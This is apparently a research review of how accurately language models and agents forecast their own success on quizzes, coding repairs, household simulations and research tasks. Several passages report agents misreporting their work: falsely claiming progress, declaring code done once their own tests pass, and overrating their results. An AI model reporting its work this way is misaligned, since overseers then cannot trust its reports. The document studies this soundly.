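The models were usually overconfident, but both versions of Claude Sonnet predicted slightly lower scores than they got. On the trivia quiz, the average gap between people's predicted and actual scores was close to zero, smaller than for most of the models, in large part because people who guessed too high offset people who guessed too low. The typical person's prediction was off by 3.5 questions, about the same as ChatGPT-4o's (3.4) and worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (2.2).

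The low AUROC values on the two quizzes don't necessarily reflect poor self-knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and people got barely more than half right. If someone guesses on nearly every question, the true success rates are all close to 50%, and even a perfect forecaster couldn't rank the answers well. Barkan and colleagues describe the AUROCs in their coding experiment as similar, but the comparison is loose because their models forecast before attempting the tasks, while those in the table had already chosen an answer.

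Playing the sketch game improved people's estimates of how many sketches they could identify, but made the chatbots' estimates worse. People were off by an average of 3.0 sketches before the game and 2.4 after it, while ChatGPT-4's average error grew from 1.5 to 3.7. Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. Both Claude models estimated their trivia scores more accurately after the quiz than before it, so doing a task doesn't always make models' estimates worse.

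### Forecasts change less than difficulty does

Overconfidence matters less if a model still lowers its forecast when a task is hard. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. They showed Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten questions at a time and asked each model how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. Each model answered the same ten questions in a separate prompt.

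People overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy (2008) explain that people know their own performance only imperfectly, so their estimates vary less than their scores do. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in the models, whose forecasts changed even less with difficulty than people's did. Llama's and Claude's forecasts changed especially little.

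The accuracy scores and calibration errors in the paper give a rough idea of how little the forecasts changed with difficulty, if we assume that the models' errors were all in the expected direction, too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Claude 3 Sonnet would then have forecast about 43% in expert physics, where it scored 27%, and about 72% in college biology, where it scored 89%. Its score was 63 points higher in college biology, but its forecast was only 29 points higher. GPT-4o's score was 57 points higher in college biology than in expert chemistry, and its forecast was about 38 points higher.

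A model whose forecasts vary too little with task difficulty will be overconfident on hard tests even if it isn't optimistic in general. Suppose a model's forecasts are right on average for tasks it solves 70% of the time, but change only half as much as its success rate as tasks get harder or easier. It will forecast 50% on tasks it solves 30% of the time, which is 20 points too high, and 80% on tasks it solves 90% of the time, which is 10 points too low. Whether the model appears overconfident therefore depends on how hard the test is, so gaps between forecast and actual success on different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

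*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports results for 12 models on a standard set of tasks and a harder set. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged about 20 points on the standard set and 42 on the harder set, and it widened for every model. The Claude model went from slightly underconfident (−2.5 points) to clearly overconfident (+20 points).

The comparison with people is less certain than the finding about models, because Xu and colleagues could not get the questions Moore and Healy had used and tested the models on different ones. The human response might be steeper partly because the difficulty of Moore and Healy's questions was easier to see.

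In their experiment, calibration also depended heavily on when the model estimated its score. In another condition, the model answered the ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error was 65 points when it estimated this way and 17 when it forecast separately, although its accuracy was nearly the same. Llama's error fell from 46 to 17 and GPT-4o's from 32 to 21. Writing out answers seems to have made the models much surer of them.

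Part of this improvement is just lower confidence across the board, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. In college biology, where Claude and Llama got about nine questions in ten right, forecasting separately raised their calibration errors from 8 and 5 points to 17. Over all nine combinations of subject and level, separate forecasts were still better. Compared with the usual method of asking for an answer and a confidence together, they cut the average error from 27 to 14.5 points for Llama, from 33 to 14 for Claude and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper reports a 58% reduction for GPT-4o, but its table of averages has the GPT-4o and Claude figures the wrong way round. The reduction for GPT-4o is 43%.)

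Xu and colleagues also asked the models to take on a role. The models stated lower confidence as a "layman" and higher confidence as an "expert", while their accuracy stayed about the same. A stated probability can therefore depend on how someone in the assigned role would be expected to talk, as well as on any information the model has about the questions.

### Tasks that combine two skills

Real work often needs several skills at once, so a model forecasting its success must account for how its chances of failing at each skill combine. A model that gets 80% of arithmetic questions and 80% of questions about dates right will get only 64% of tasks that need both right, if its errors are independent. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether models allow for this. The benchmark, published in April 2026, covers 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. It contains about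 250,000 evaluation instances, each consisting of one model's response to one question in one format and condition.

Wang first measured each model on 5,000 questions in eight domains: arithmetic, logical, spatial, temporal, linguistic, social, factual and procedural. Each combined task draws on two of these domains. The larger of two sets has 112 tasks and covers all 28 pairs. In a fresh session, with no access to its earlier scores, the model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it would answer the combined task correctly.

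The *compositional calibration error* (CCE) measures how much worse the forecasts are on combined tasks than on one of the component domains. For a task that combines domains A and B, with forecasts p and accuracies a, it is the average over tasks of

|p(A and B) − a(A and B)| − |p(A) − a(A)|.

Suppose a model forecasts 80% on arithmetic and gets 70% right, an error of 10 points. On a task that combines arithmetic with dates, it forecasts 75% and gets 25% right, an error of 50 points. The combined task contributes the difference between the two errors, 0.40, to the CCE. A CCE of zero would mean that combining skills made the forecasts no worse.

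On a first set of about 25 tasks, the CCE of 15 models ranged from 0.500 to 0.943. On the larger set, the CCE of 16 models ranged from 0.434 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 0.758 (Mixtral 8x22B). Models did much worse on some pairs of domains than on others. The average was 0.73 for linguistic and social tasks but 0.22 for procedural and social ones.

These values probably exaggerate the problem. If a model attempts each combined task only once, its accuracy on that task is either 0 or 1, so a correct forecast of 50% will be off by 50 points every time. Subtracting the second term doesn't remove this error, because accuracy in a single domain is an average over many questions and doesn't have it. A perfect forecaster could therefore have a CCE of 0.5 on tasks with even odds.

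Regardless of this, every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54% on the larger set, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points. It isn't clear that combining skills causes this overconfidence. A task that needs two skills is usually harder than a task that needs one, and forecasts that change little with difficulty would be too high on any harder task. Wang balanced the tasks between each model's strong and weak domains and still found an average CCE of 0.529, but this doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation. A better control would compare combined tasks with single-skill questions that the model gets right equally often.

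### From self-knowledge to decisions

Wang also tested what models do about their weaknesses, using 597 further tasks. Each task had two parts from different domains, and the model could answer each part itself, use a tool or pass the question on. A domain counted as weak if the model's accuracy there had been below its own median. The *confident failure rate* is the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered itself and got wrong.

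With no extra information, this rate averaged 60.0%. When Wang gave the models their own scores in each domain, it was 60.5%. Adding an instruction about how to act on the scores lowered it to 51.4%. When a separate program used the scores to decide which parts the model could answer by itself, the rate fell to 14.3%.

Wang concludes that models partly know their weaknesses but fail to act on them. The evidence for the first half is weak. The benchmark's main measure of self-knowledge, the MIRROR gap, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. Wang treats a positive gap as overconfidence, but the measure only compares two accuracies, and an absolute difference can't be negative. The bets are also a poor substitute for probabilities, because a model gains or loses exactly what it stakes, so its best strategy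 is to bet the maximum whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

The second half has better support, because it doesn't require the models to have any self-knowledge. Wang supplied the scores, and the models kept answering questions in their weak domains. So even a model with accurate information about its own strengths may not act on it unless something else directs it to.

The large drop in the last condition was close to guaranteed, because the program took weak-domain questions away from the model and the failure rate counts only questions the model answered itself. The model would have handled about 39% of the questions passed on without failing. The benefit also depends on how accurate the person or tool that takes over is. Overall success rises from 37% to 47% if they are right half of the time, and to 62% if they are right 80% of the time. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent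 (the highest confident failure rate for a single model is 0.937 in the text and 1.000 in a table), so small differences between models deserve little weight.

Barkan and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an experiment with paid contracts. Models mostly chose in line with their stated probabilities, but they chose poorly because those probabilities were too high. The prompts may explain the difference, since this experiment asked for the probability and the decision in the same reply, with the forecast immediately before the choice.

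## Forecasts before, during and after long agentic tasks

An agent learns about a task as it works, for example from whether it finds the faulty file or whether its tests pass, so its later forecasts should be better than its first. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks and its forecasts are calibrated at every stage, they will average 40% at the start, halfway through and at the end. Only their spread should grow, because they should rise on the runs that are going well and fall on the others. If the first forecasts are too high on average, later ones should be lower.

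Models' average confidence rises in some experiments on long tasks and falls in others. On coding tasks, these changes often do little to distinguish the runs that will succeed from those that will fail.

### A forecast after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve when they had agents repair software from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. They excluded one problem because of a technical fault and tested ten configurations on the other 499. Five were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 at two reasoning settings) and five from Anthropic's Claude family. Four had reasoning switched on: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5.

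The agent had good reason to estimate carefully. It was told that the experiment measured the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the repairs, that a task might be impossible, and that 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed. It made its first forecast after the first call, so this wasn't quite an advance forecast, but an agent can't have done much by then beyond looking at a file or two.

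Every configuration was overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. It was also the weakest model at the repairs, which may explain the change, since a weak agent runs into more evidence of failure. When an agent submitted its work early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to all the later steps. The average therefore always covers the same tasks, so the rise in the Sonnet models' confidence can't be due to easy tasks dropping out.

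Some agents became better at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than at the first step. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first grew faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but their confidence on the failed tasks later caught up.

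Some of that early gain may come from speed alone. After 15 calls, an agent on an easy task may be almost finished while an agent on a hard one is still searching for the fault, so an observer could guess which task is easier from how far each agent has got. Several Sonnet models recovered after submitting their edits, when they were told that the repository would now be tested and asked how likely the edits were to have worked. Their AUROC improved significantly at that point, even though they had done no more work on the code.

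Reasoning models forecast no better than other models and sometimes worse, which surprised Barkan and colleagues. Most of these comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between models. GPT-5.1 offers the cleanest comparison because it was tested with reasoning on and off. Its ranking improved over the course of the tasks with reasoning off but not with reasoning on, though a result from one model is only weak evidence that reasoning makes forecasts worse.

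### A second instance as the forecaster

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for a forecast, while Kaddour and colleagues, in a February 2026 paper, asked a separate instance of the same model that had taken no part in the repair. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose required changes average 107 lines across about four files. Each run could take up to about 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

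Before a run, the forecaster received the task and the untouched code. During the run, it received the record of the agent's work up to 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it received the finished patch, applied to the code. The table gives the average forecast and the AUROC at each stage, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them. The last row comes from a prompt with instructions to look for bugs.

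| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| 25% of steps | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% of steps | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
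| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Forecasts made before the run were at least twice as high as the success rates. Gemini's averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts on solved tasks were below 30%.

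All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the run than after it. Kaddour and colleagues call this suggestive, and the evidence is no stronger than that, because with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals are wide and overlap heavily. By chance alone, all three differences would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, even if the models had been tested on separate tasks.

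Even equal AUROCs before and after the run would be a poor result, because reviewers of a finished patch should do better than advance forecasters. Before a run, chance can still affect the outcome, which limits the AUROC any forecaster can reach. Once the patch exists, it determines whether the tests pass, so a perfect reviewer would have an AUROC of 1. The reviewers had far more information than the advance forecasters, but it did not measurably improve their predictions.

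Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the task's difficulty. In one of their examples, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The advance forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as getting the setting's exact name in the underlying Chromium engine without a reference. The reviewer saw a patch that supplied a name, judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

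The reviewers could read the code but not run it, because Kaddour and colleagues wanted to keep them from seeing test results. Few people would impose this restriction in practice. A reviewer that could run the patch might do much better, so these AUROCs fairly measure how well the reviewers judge code by reading it, but are probably too low for review in general.

### Falling confidence during the run

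Confidence fell steadily between the first and third checkpoints, dropping in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. GPT and Gemini had been overconfident, so the drop brought their average confidence closer to the success rate. Claude's average started above the success rate and ended 10 points below it.

Most of this doubt did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed, so larger drops were weakly associated with success. Stopping runs when confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to end a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

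Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point and stayed there. With 22 successes and 78 failures, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval around 0.64 of about 0.50 to 0.78, so its later forecasts may or may not separate successes from failures better than chance.

The prompt may have contributed to the decline, because the forecaster was asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Almost all debugging sessions, including successful ones, contain dead ends and failed commands. The reviewer of the finished patch saw none of that history. Claude's average forecast rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch, more because the forecaster was looking at different material than because of the last quarter of the work.

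### Looking for bugs, and correcting the numbers afterwards

Asking reviewers to find fault might make them less easily reassured. Kaddour and colleagues told them to search for bugs, missed cases and ways the patch could fail before giving a probability of success. Average forecasts fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, and the share of failed tasks with a forecast of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. The longer search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

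In one example, an agent had to make a missing identifier appear in search results on Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that the code that builds the output would still omit the identifier. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

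The reviewer in the example found a real fault, but the averages could have improved even if reviewers had found none. When forecasts are much too high, anything that lowers them improves calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the new prompt lowered forecasts more on failures than on successes. GPT's forecasts fell about equally, by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so the AUROCs of both models rose. Neither difference is statistically significant, so it is still unproven that the prompt helps to rank patches rather than only lowering forecasts.

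For GPT, the fitted correction described in the first section gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested the correction on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. Because GPT's forecasts barely distinguished good patches from bad, the corrected forecasts are presumably close to 35% on nearly every task, so they don't help in deciding which patches to check.

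Combining forecasts involved the same trade-off. Taking the lower of the forecasts made before and after the run reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher gave GPT its best AUROC under any method, 0.68, but also its largest overconfidence gap.

Comparing forecasts from different models did not help much either. Before the runs, all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these agreements were correct. Gemini predicted success for almost every task, so nearly all the agreements must have been predictions of success. Presumably these counted as correct only if all three models solved the task, which would explain why 13% is lower than any of the three success rates. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

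Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the models rated their own work more highly. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. The researchers describe this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. A simpler reading is that both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT solved more of the tasks in the full experiment. The forecasts were far too high for other models' patches as well, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

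### Household tasks with hidden mishaps

Both coding studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from later in 2026: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Each model controlled a figure in a simulated home and attempted 100 tasks, from waving a hand to multi-step ones such as washing its face and then eating bread. The model had between 2 and 15 rounds, depending on the task.

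In each round, the model received a picture from the figure's point of view, a list of visible objects and a history of its past actions and reports. It assessed its own progress and then chose one of 42 actions. The simulator sometimes introduced faults without notifying the model, such as dropping a held object or making a door unresponsive. About half of the runs had at least one such fault, so a model that assumed its actions had worked would often be wrong.

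In each forecast, the model listed the task requirements it expected to meet by the end and gave the probability that this list was exactly right. A model could therefore be highly confident that it would fail. Most lists contained every requirement, so the stated probability was usually a forecast of complete success. Models left their forecasts unchanged from one round to the next 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

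Before starting, all eight models predicted nearly complete success. As they worked, they lowered their predictions towards what they would achieve. Their judgements after the task were more accurate than their forecasts before it, though still too optimistic. The models rarely revised their forecasts, but the revisions usually helped, raising accuracy by an average of 36 to 59 points, depending on the model.

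Over the same runs, the models became worse at judging how much they had already done. In the last third of a run, they overestimated current progress by 11 to 22 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easier to judge at the start because nothing is finished, which a model can report correctly without checking anything. Later, some requirements are met and others aren't, and a mishap may have undone one that was met earlier. Forecasts of the final result can improve more easily, because a prediction of near-total success can hardly change without becoming more accurate.

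Many of the errors occurred because models relied on their plan rather than on the image. One model, told to eat bread, picked up an aubergine, ate it and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress. Another accidentally dropped its bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten, although the bread was visible on the floor and the character's hunger level hadn't changed.

These mistakes affected the forecasts. Models became more confident in their final forecast after reporting progress that hadn't happened, though the increase was smaller than after real progress. When the forecast changed at the same time as a false report, predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points and the forecast's accuracy fell by an average of 27 points.

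Stated confidence was too high before the tasks and mostly too high after them. Calibration error ranged from 14 to 55 points before the tasks and from 9 to 35 points after. A fitted correction reduced the error before the tasks to between 7 and 13 points. Yang and colleagues tested each correction on tasks they had not used to fit it, so their result is better evidence than the GPT figure that such corrections work on new tasks of the same kind.

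AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 for forecasts made before the tasks and from 0.69 to 0.86 for those made after, rising for five models and falling for three. These scores are far above the coding results, but they don't show that newer models forecast better, because the test mixed very easy tasks with hard ones, which makes ranking easier, and scored whether a list was right instead of whether the task succeeded.

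### Why confidence rises in some runs and falls in others

The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while Claude Opus 4.5's confidence in the runs it was monitoring fell 41 points between the one-quarter and three-quarter marks. An obvious explanation is that the Sonnet models were reporting on themselves. An agent in the middle of a task can see its own plan and earlier forecasts, and it made each edit because the edit seemed right. A fresh instance monitoring the run isn't committed to any of those choices. It reads a record full of wrong turns, with the job still unfinished, and is prompted to look for confusion.

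That may be part of the answer, but other results don't fit it. GPT-4o and the household agents were reporting on themselves when they became less confident. The reviewers of finished patches were separate instances, yet their average forecasts were 10 to 44 points higher than those made three quarters of the way through the runs.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models (two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at every step. Most of the questions required long web searches. Halfway through, the models' confidence averaged 77%, while their success rate was 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, even though they were judging their own work.

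The average combines opposite changes on correct and wrong answers. Compared with its mean over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher on correct answers and 6 points lower on wrong ones. This is close to the ideal pattern, in which forecasts for correct and wrong answers separate while the average changes little, but the separation came very late. AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through the run and below 0.70 at 90%, then rose to 0.85 at completion.

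Li and colleagues attribute the delay to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and it did so more than eight times in the average run. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence drifted down from 70% to 55% as it searched for the clues separately, then rose to 85% once it combined them and found a candidate. The early ratings reflected its confidence in leads it was about to drop. If such ratings generally measure confidence in the current lead, they aren't forecasts of eventual success, which is the target Hathidara set for trained agents.

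A better explanation for the rises and falls in confidence may be the evidence the forecaster sees, regardless of who asks for the forecast. Failed searches and unfinished work lower confidence, while work that looks complete raises it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents declare a request done once their own tests pass, although passing those tests barely lowers the chance of a mistake. A coding agent that sees its fix pass a test it wrote will probably grow more confident whether or not the fix is right, whereas a research agent that finds no answer has no similar source of reassurance.

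The difficulty of the tasks also matters. Agents failed around three quarters of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, which gave a monitor more failures to detect than the easier Verified set would have. The wording of the question matters as well. The household models lowered their predictions of what they would achieve, but by the end they were more confident that those predictions were right. A direct test of self-reporting would give an agent and a fresh instance the same partial record and ask them the same question. Neither coding study did this, so they can't separate the effect of self-reporting from the effects of the prompt, the tasks and the choice of models.

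Mid-run confidence was more useful in Li and colleagues' test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. For three models, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence predicts the result better on these tasks because changes to files are harder to abandon than a web search. The agents could also run their code, unlike the monitors that Kaddour and colleagues used, and the tasks may have varied more in difficulty. For research questions, Li and colleagues found that letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it based on early confidence.

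### Newer models judging finished code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could tell right code from wrong. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request on another attempt. Every model then accepted or rejected each of the 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written it.

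The verdicts were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Depending on the reviewer, both verdicts were right for only 4% to 19% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each piece of code.

This test was harder than the one Kaddour and colleagues set, in which reviewers could score above chance just by recognising which tasks were difficult. Here both pieces of code answer the same request, so judging difficulty doesn't help and the reviewer has to find the mistake. The results therefore don't show that newer models have become worse at review. They also don't measure how confident the reviewers were, because the verdicts didn't include probabilities. But they provide no evidence that the weakness disappeared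 with the models of early 2026.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents the demanding task of rebuilding a program from scratch, using only its documentation and a working copy to experiment on, then asked them to score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. The study was preliminary and measured estimates of quality, not of the probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and the scores they gave themselves were only weakly related to how well they had done on a particular program. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated consistently, sometimes scoring itself in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50.

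Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Its accuracy in this study was 96.8%, so it had very little room to overestimate. The underestimates may also be another case of estimates changing less than performance does, as on the short tasks. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did badly on one program, the source code of the PHP language. Both recognised that something had gone wrong but guessed about 70%, when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

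## Whether forecasts get worse as tasks approach the boundary

Most studies of self-forecasts average over whole benchmarks, so they don't directly test whether forecasts get worse near the boundary. Barkan and colleagues, for example, recorded only one attempt at each Python problem. A model that fails once might never solve the problem or might solve it nine times in ten, so a single attempt doesn't show whether a problem is near the boundary.

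A direct test would compare a model's forecast for each task with its success rate over many attempts. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, defines a score for this comparison. Plotting the forecast error against the success rate would show whether the error peaks at intermediate success rates. A few recent studies have collected suitable data, but none has published that plot, so the answer has to come from several partial tests.

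Repeated attempts don't help if researchers pool them all into one AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two Django repairs that one agent attempted ten times each. It succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A forecaster who states these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but can't tell which run of either task will fail. In general,

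pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks),

where w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task. In two collections of coding runs that they studied, w was less than 0.07%. With only one attempt per problem it is exactly zero, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes. A high AUROC on a whole benchmark therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a forecaster can tell apart attempts at the same task.

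### Forecasts across repeated attempts at one task

In October 2026, Hathidara compared an agent's forecasts across repeated attempts. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted 128 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and stated after every action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. About 20% of its attempts succeeded. On 20 of the tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

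An agent can be more confident during successful attempts for three reasons: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. The last is a serious problem in ALFWorld because successful and failed attempts differ in length. A rule that ignores the agent and scores each step lower than the one before has an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, compared with 0.740 for the agent's own confidence. Over the first three steps, the same rule does no better than chance, so Hathidara bases most comparisons on those steps.

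Hathidara separates the three reasons with four versions of AUROC. The *pooled* version compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one. The *between-task* version first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks can raise the score. The *within-task* version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of the task's difficulty. The *depth-matched* version also requires the two steps to have the same step number, so being near the end can't raise the score. The table gives the results before any training, with 95% confidence intervals for the within-task comparisons, and includes a larger model from the same family.

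| AUROC | Steps | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 (0.515–0.696) | 0.456 (0.395–0.519) |
| Within-task | First only | 0.529 (0.432–0.620) | 0.400 (0.309–0.493) |
| Depth-matched | All | 0.633 (0.565–0.715) | 0.616 (0.572–0.667) |

Much of the drop from 0.825 to 0.606 follows from the definition of the within-task measure rather than from worse forecasting at the boundary. A perfect forecaster that knows only the task gives every attempt at it the same probability, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. At the first step, the agent has chosen an action but has had no response from the environment, so a perfect forecaster would also score close to 0.5 there unless that first choice matters a great deal.

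The between-task figure is also less informative about the boundary than it seems, because the agent always succeeded or always failed on 108 of the 128 tasks, so ranking tasks mostly meant separating clear cases. Neither figure measures how far the agent's confidence on a task with mixed outcomes was from its success rate on that task, which a person would want to know when deciding whether to delegate it.

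The 7B agent didn't really make advance forecasts either. With randomness turned off, its first-step output was a 50% chance of success on each of 64 tasks. It began to rank tasks only after the environment had responded to its first action.

The within-task estimates are rough because they come from only about 20 tasks with mixed outcomes. On 45 tasks from the training pool, the 7B agent scored 0.677 in the first three steps, compared with 0.606 on the test tasks. The 14B agent's score of 0.400 would mean it was more confident at the start of attempts that later failed than of those that succeeded. The interval for that score excludes 0.5, but Hathidara reports so many intervals that a few will exclude 0.5 by chance.

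### Training an agent to expect its failures

Hathidara then trained the 7B agent to forecast better. In each of 120 rounds, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. The training rewarded every step of an attempt that did better than the average of the six. It also used the Brier score to reward stated confidences that were close to the outcome of the whole attempt. Four versions added different terms to control how widely the confidences spread or to balance successes and failures. A control version rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format.

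The trained agents recognised earlier which tasks they would fail. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700 at the first step, and from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790 over the first three steps. The control barely improved. Before training, 49% of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts, and after training 56% to 66% did. The agents' success rate stayed at about 20%.

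But the agents didn't become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. After training, within-task AUROC over the first three steps was between 0.585 and 0.661. When Hathidara compared only tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training, AUROC was slightly lower after training in all four versions, though none of the changes was statistically significant. These comparisons used between 7 and 13 tasks, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

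The training method helps explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, there is no successful attempt to compare them with, but the reward still lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step. This teaches the agent to recognise hopeless tasks.

Calibration improved more, but this improvement was less meaningful. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mainly because the agent became less confident about everything. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which is lower than the 20% success rate because failed attempts contain more steps. Forecasting 6% at every step would have produced almost no calibration error.

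Hathidara reports one exception, a set of text adventure games called TextWorld. There the paired comparison showed statistically significant within-task gains of 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps, but no gain over the whole game. This is weak evidence that the agent learned to predict how an attempt would go, because its within-task AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.506 after training, compared with 0.517 for the control version. So Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the confidence reward. In a third environment, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded so rarely that only two or three tasks had mixed outcomes.

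### How much chance leaves to forecast

An agent's inability to predict which attempts will fail reflects ignorance if other methods can predict it, but if none can, the outcome may not be settled yet. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained external monitors on tens of thousands of recorded coding runs. On 67,074 runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B, the monitors' within-task AUROC stayed near chance, between 0.49 and 0.50, from the second turn to the twentieth. On runs of three older Llama models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Even purpose-built monitors therefore have little success early in a run, and the Qwen agent's 0.606 isn't poor by comparison.

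Chance also explains much of the variation in results across a whole benchmark. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analysed repeated attempts by two Llama models at 522 software repairs. Differences in difficulty between repairs explained 53% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same repair explained 42%. The rest came mostly from particular models being better at particular repairs. So even a forecaster who knew each model's exact chance of success on each repair would have a Brier score about 42% as large as the score from always predicting the average success rate.

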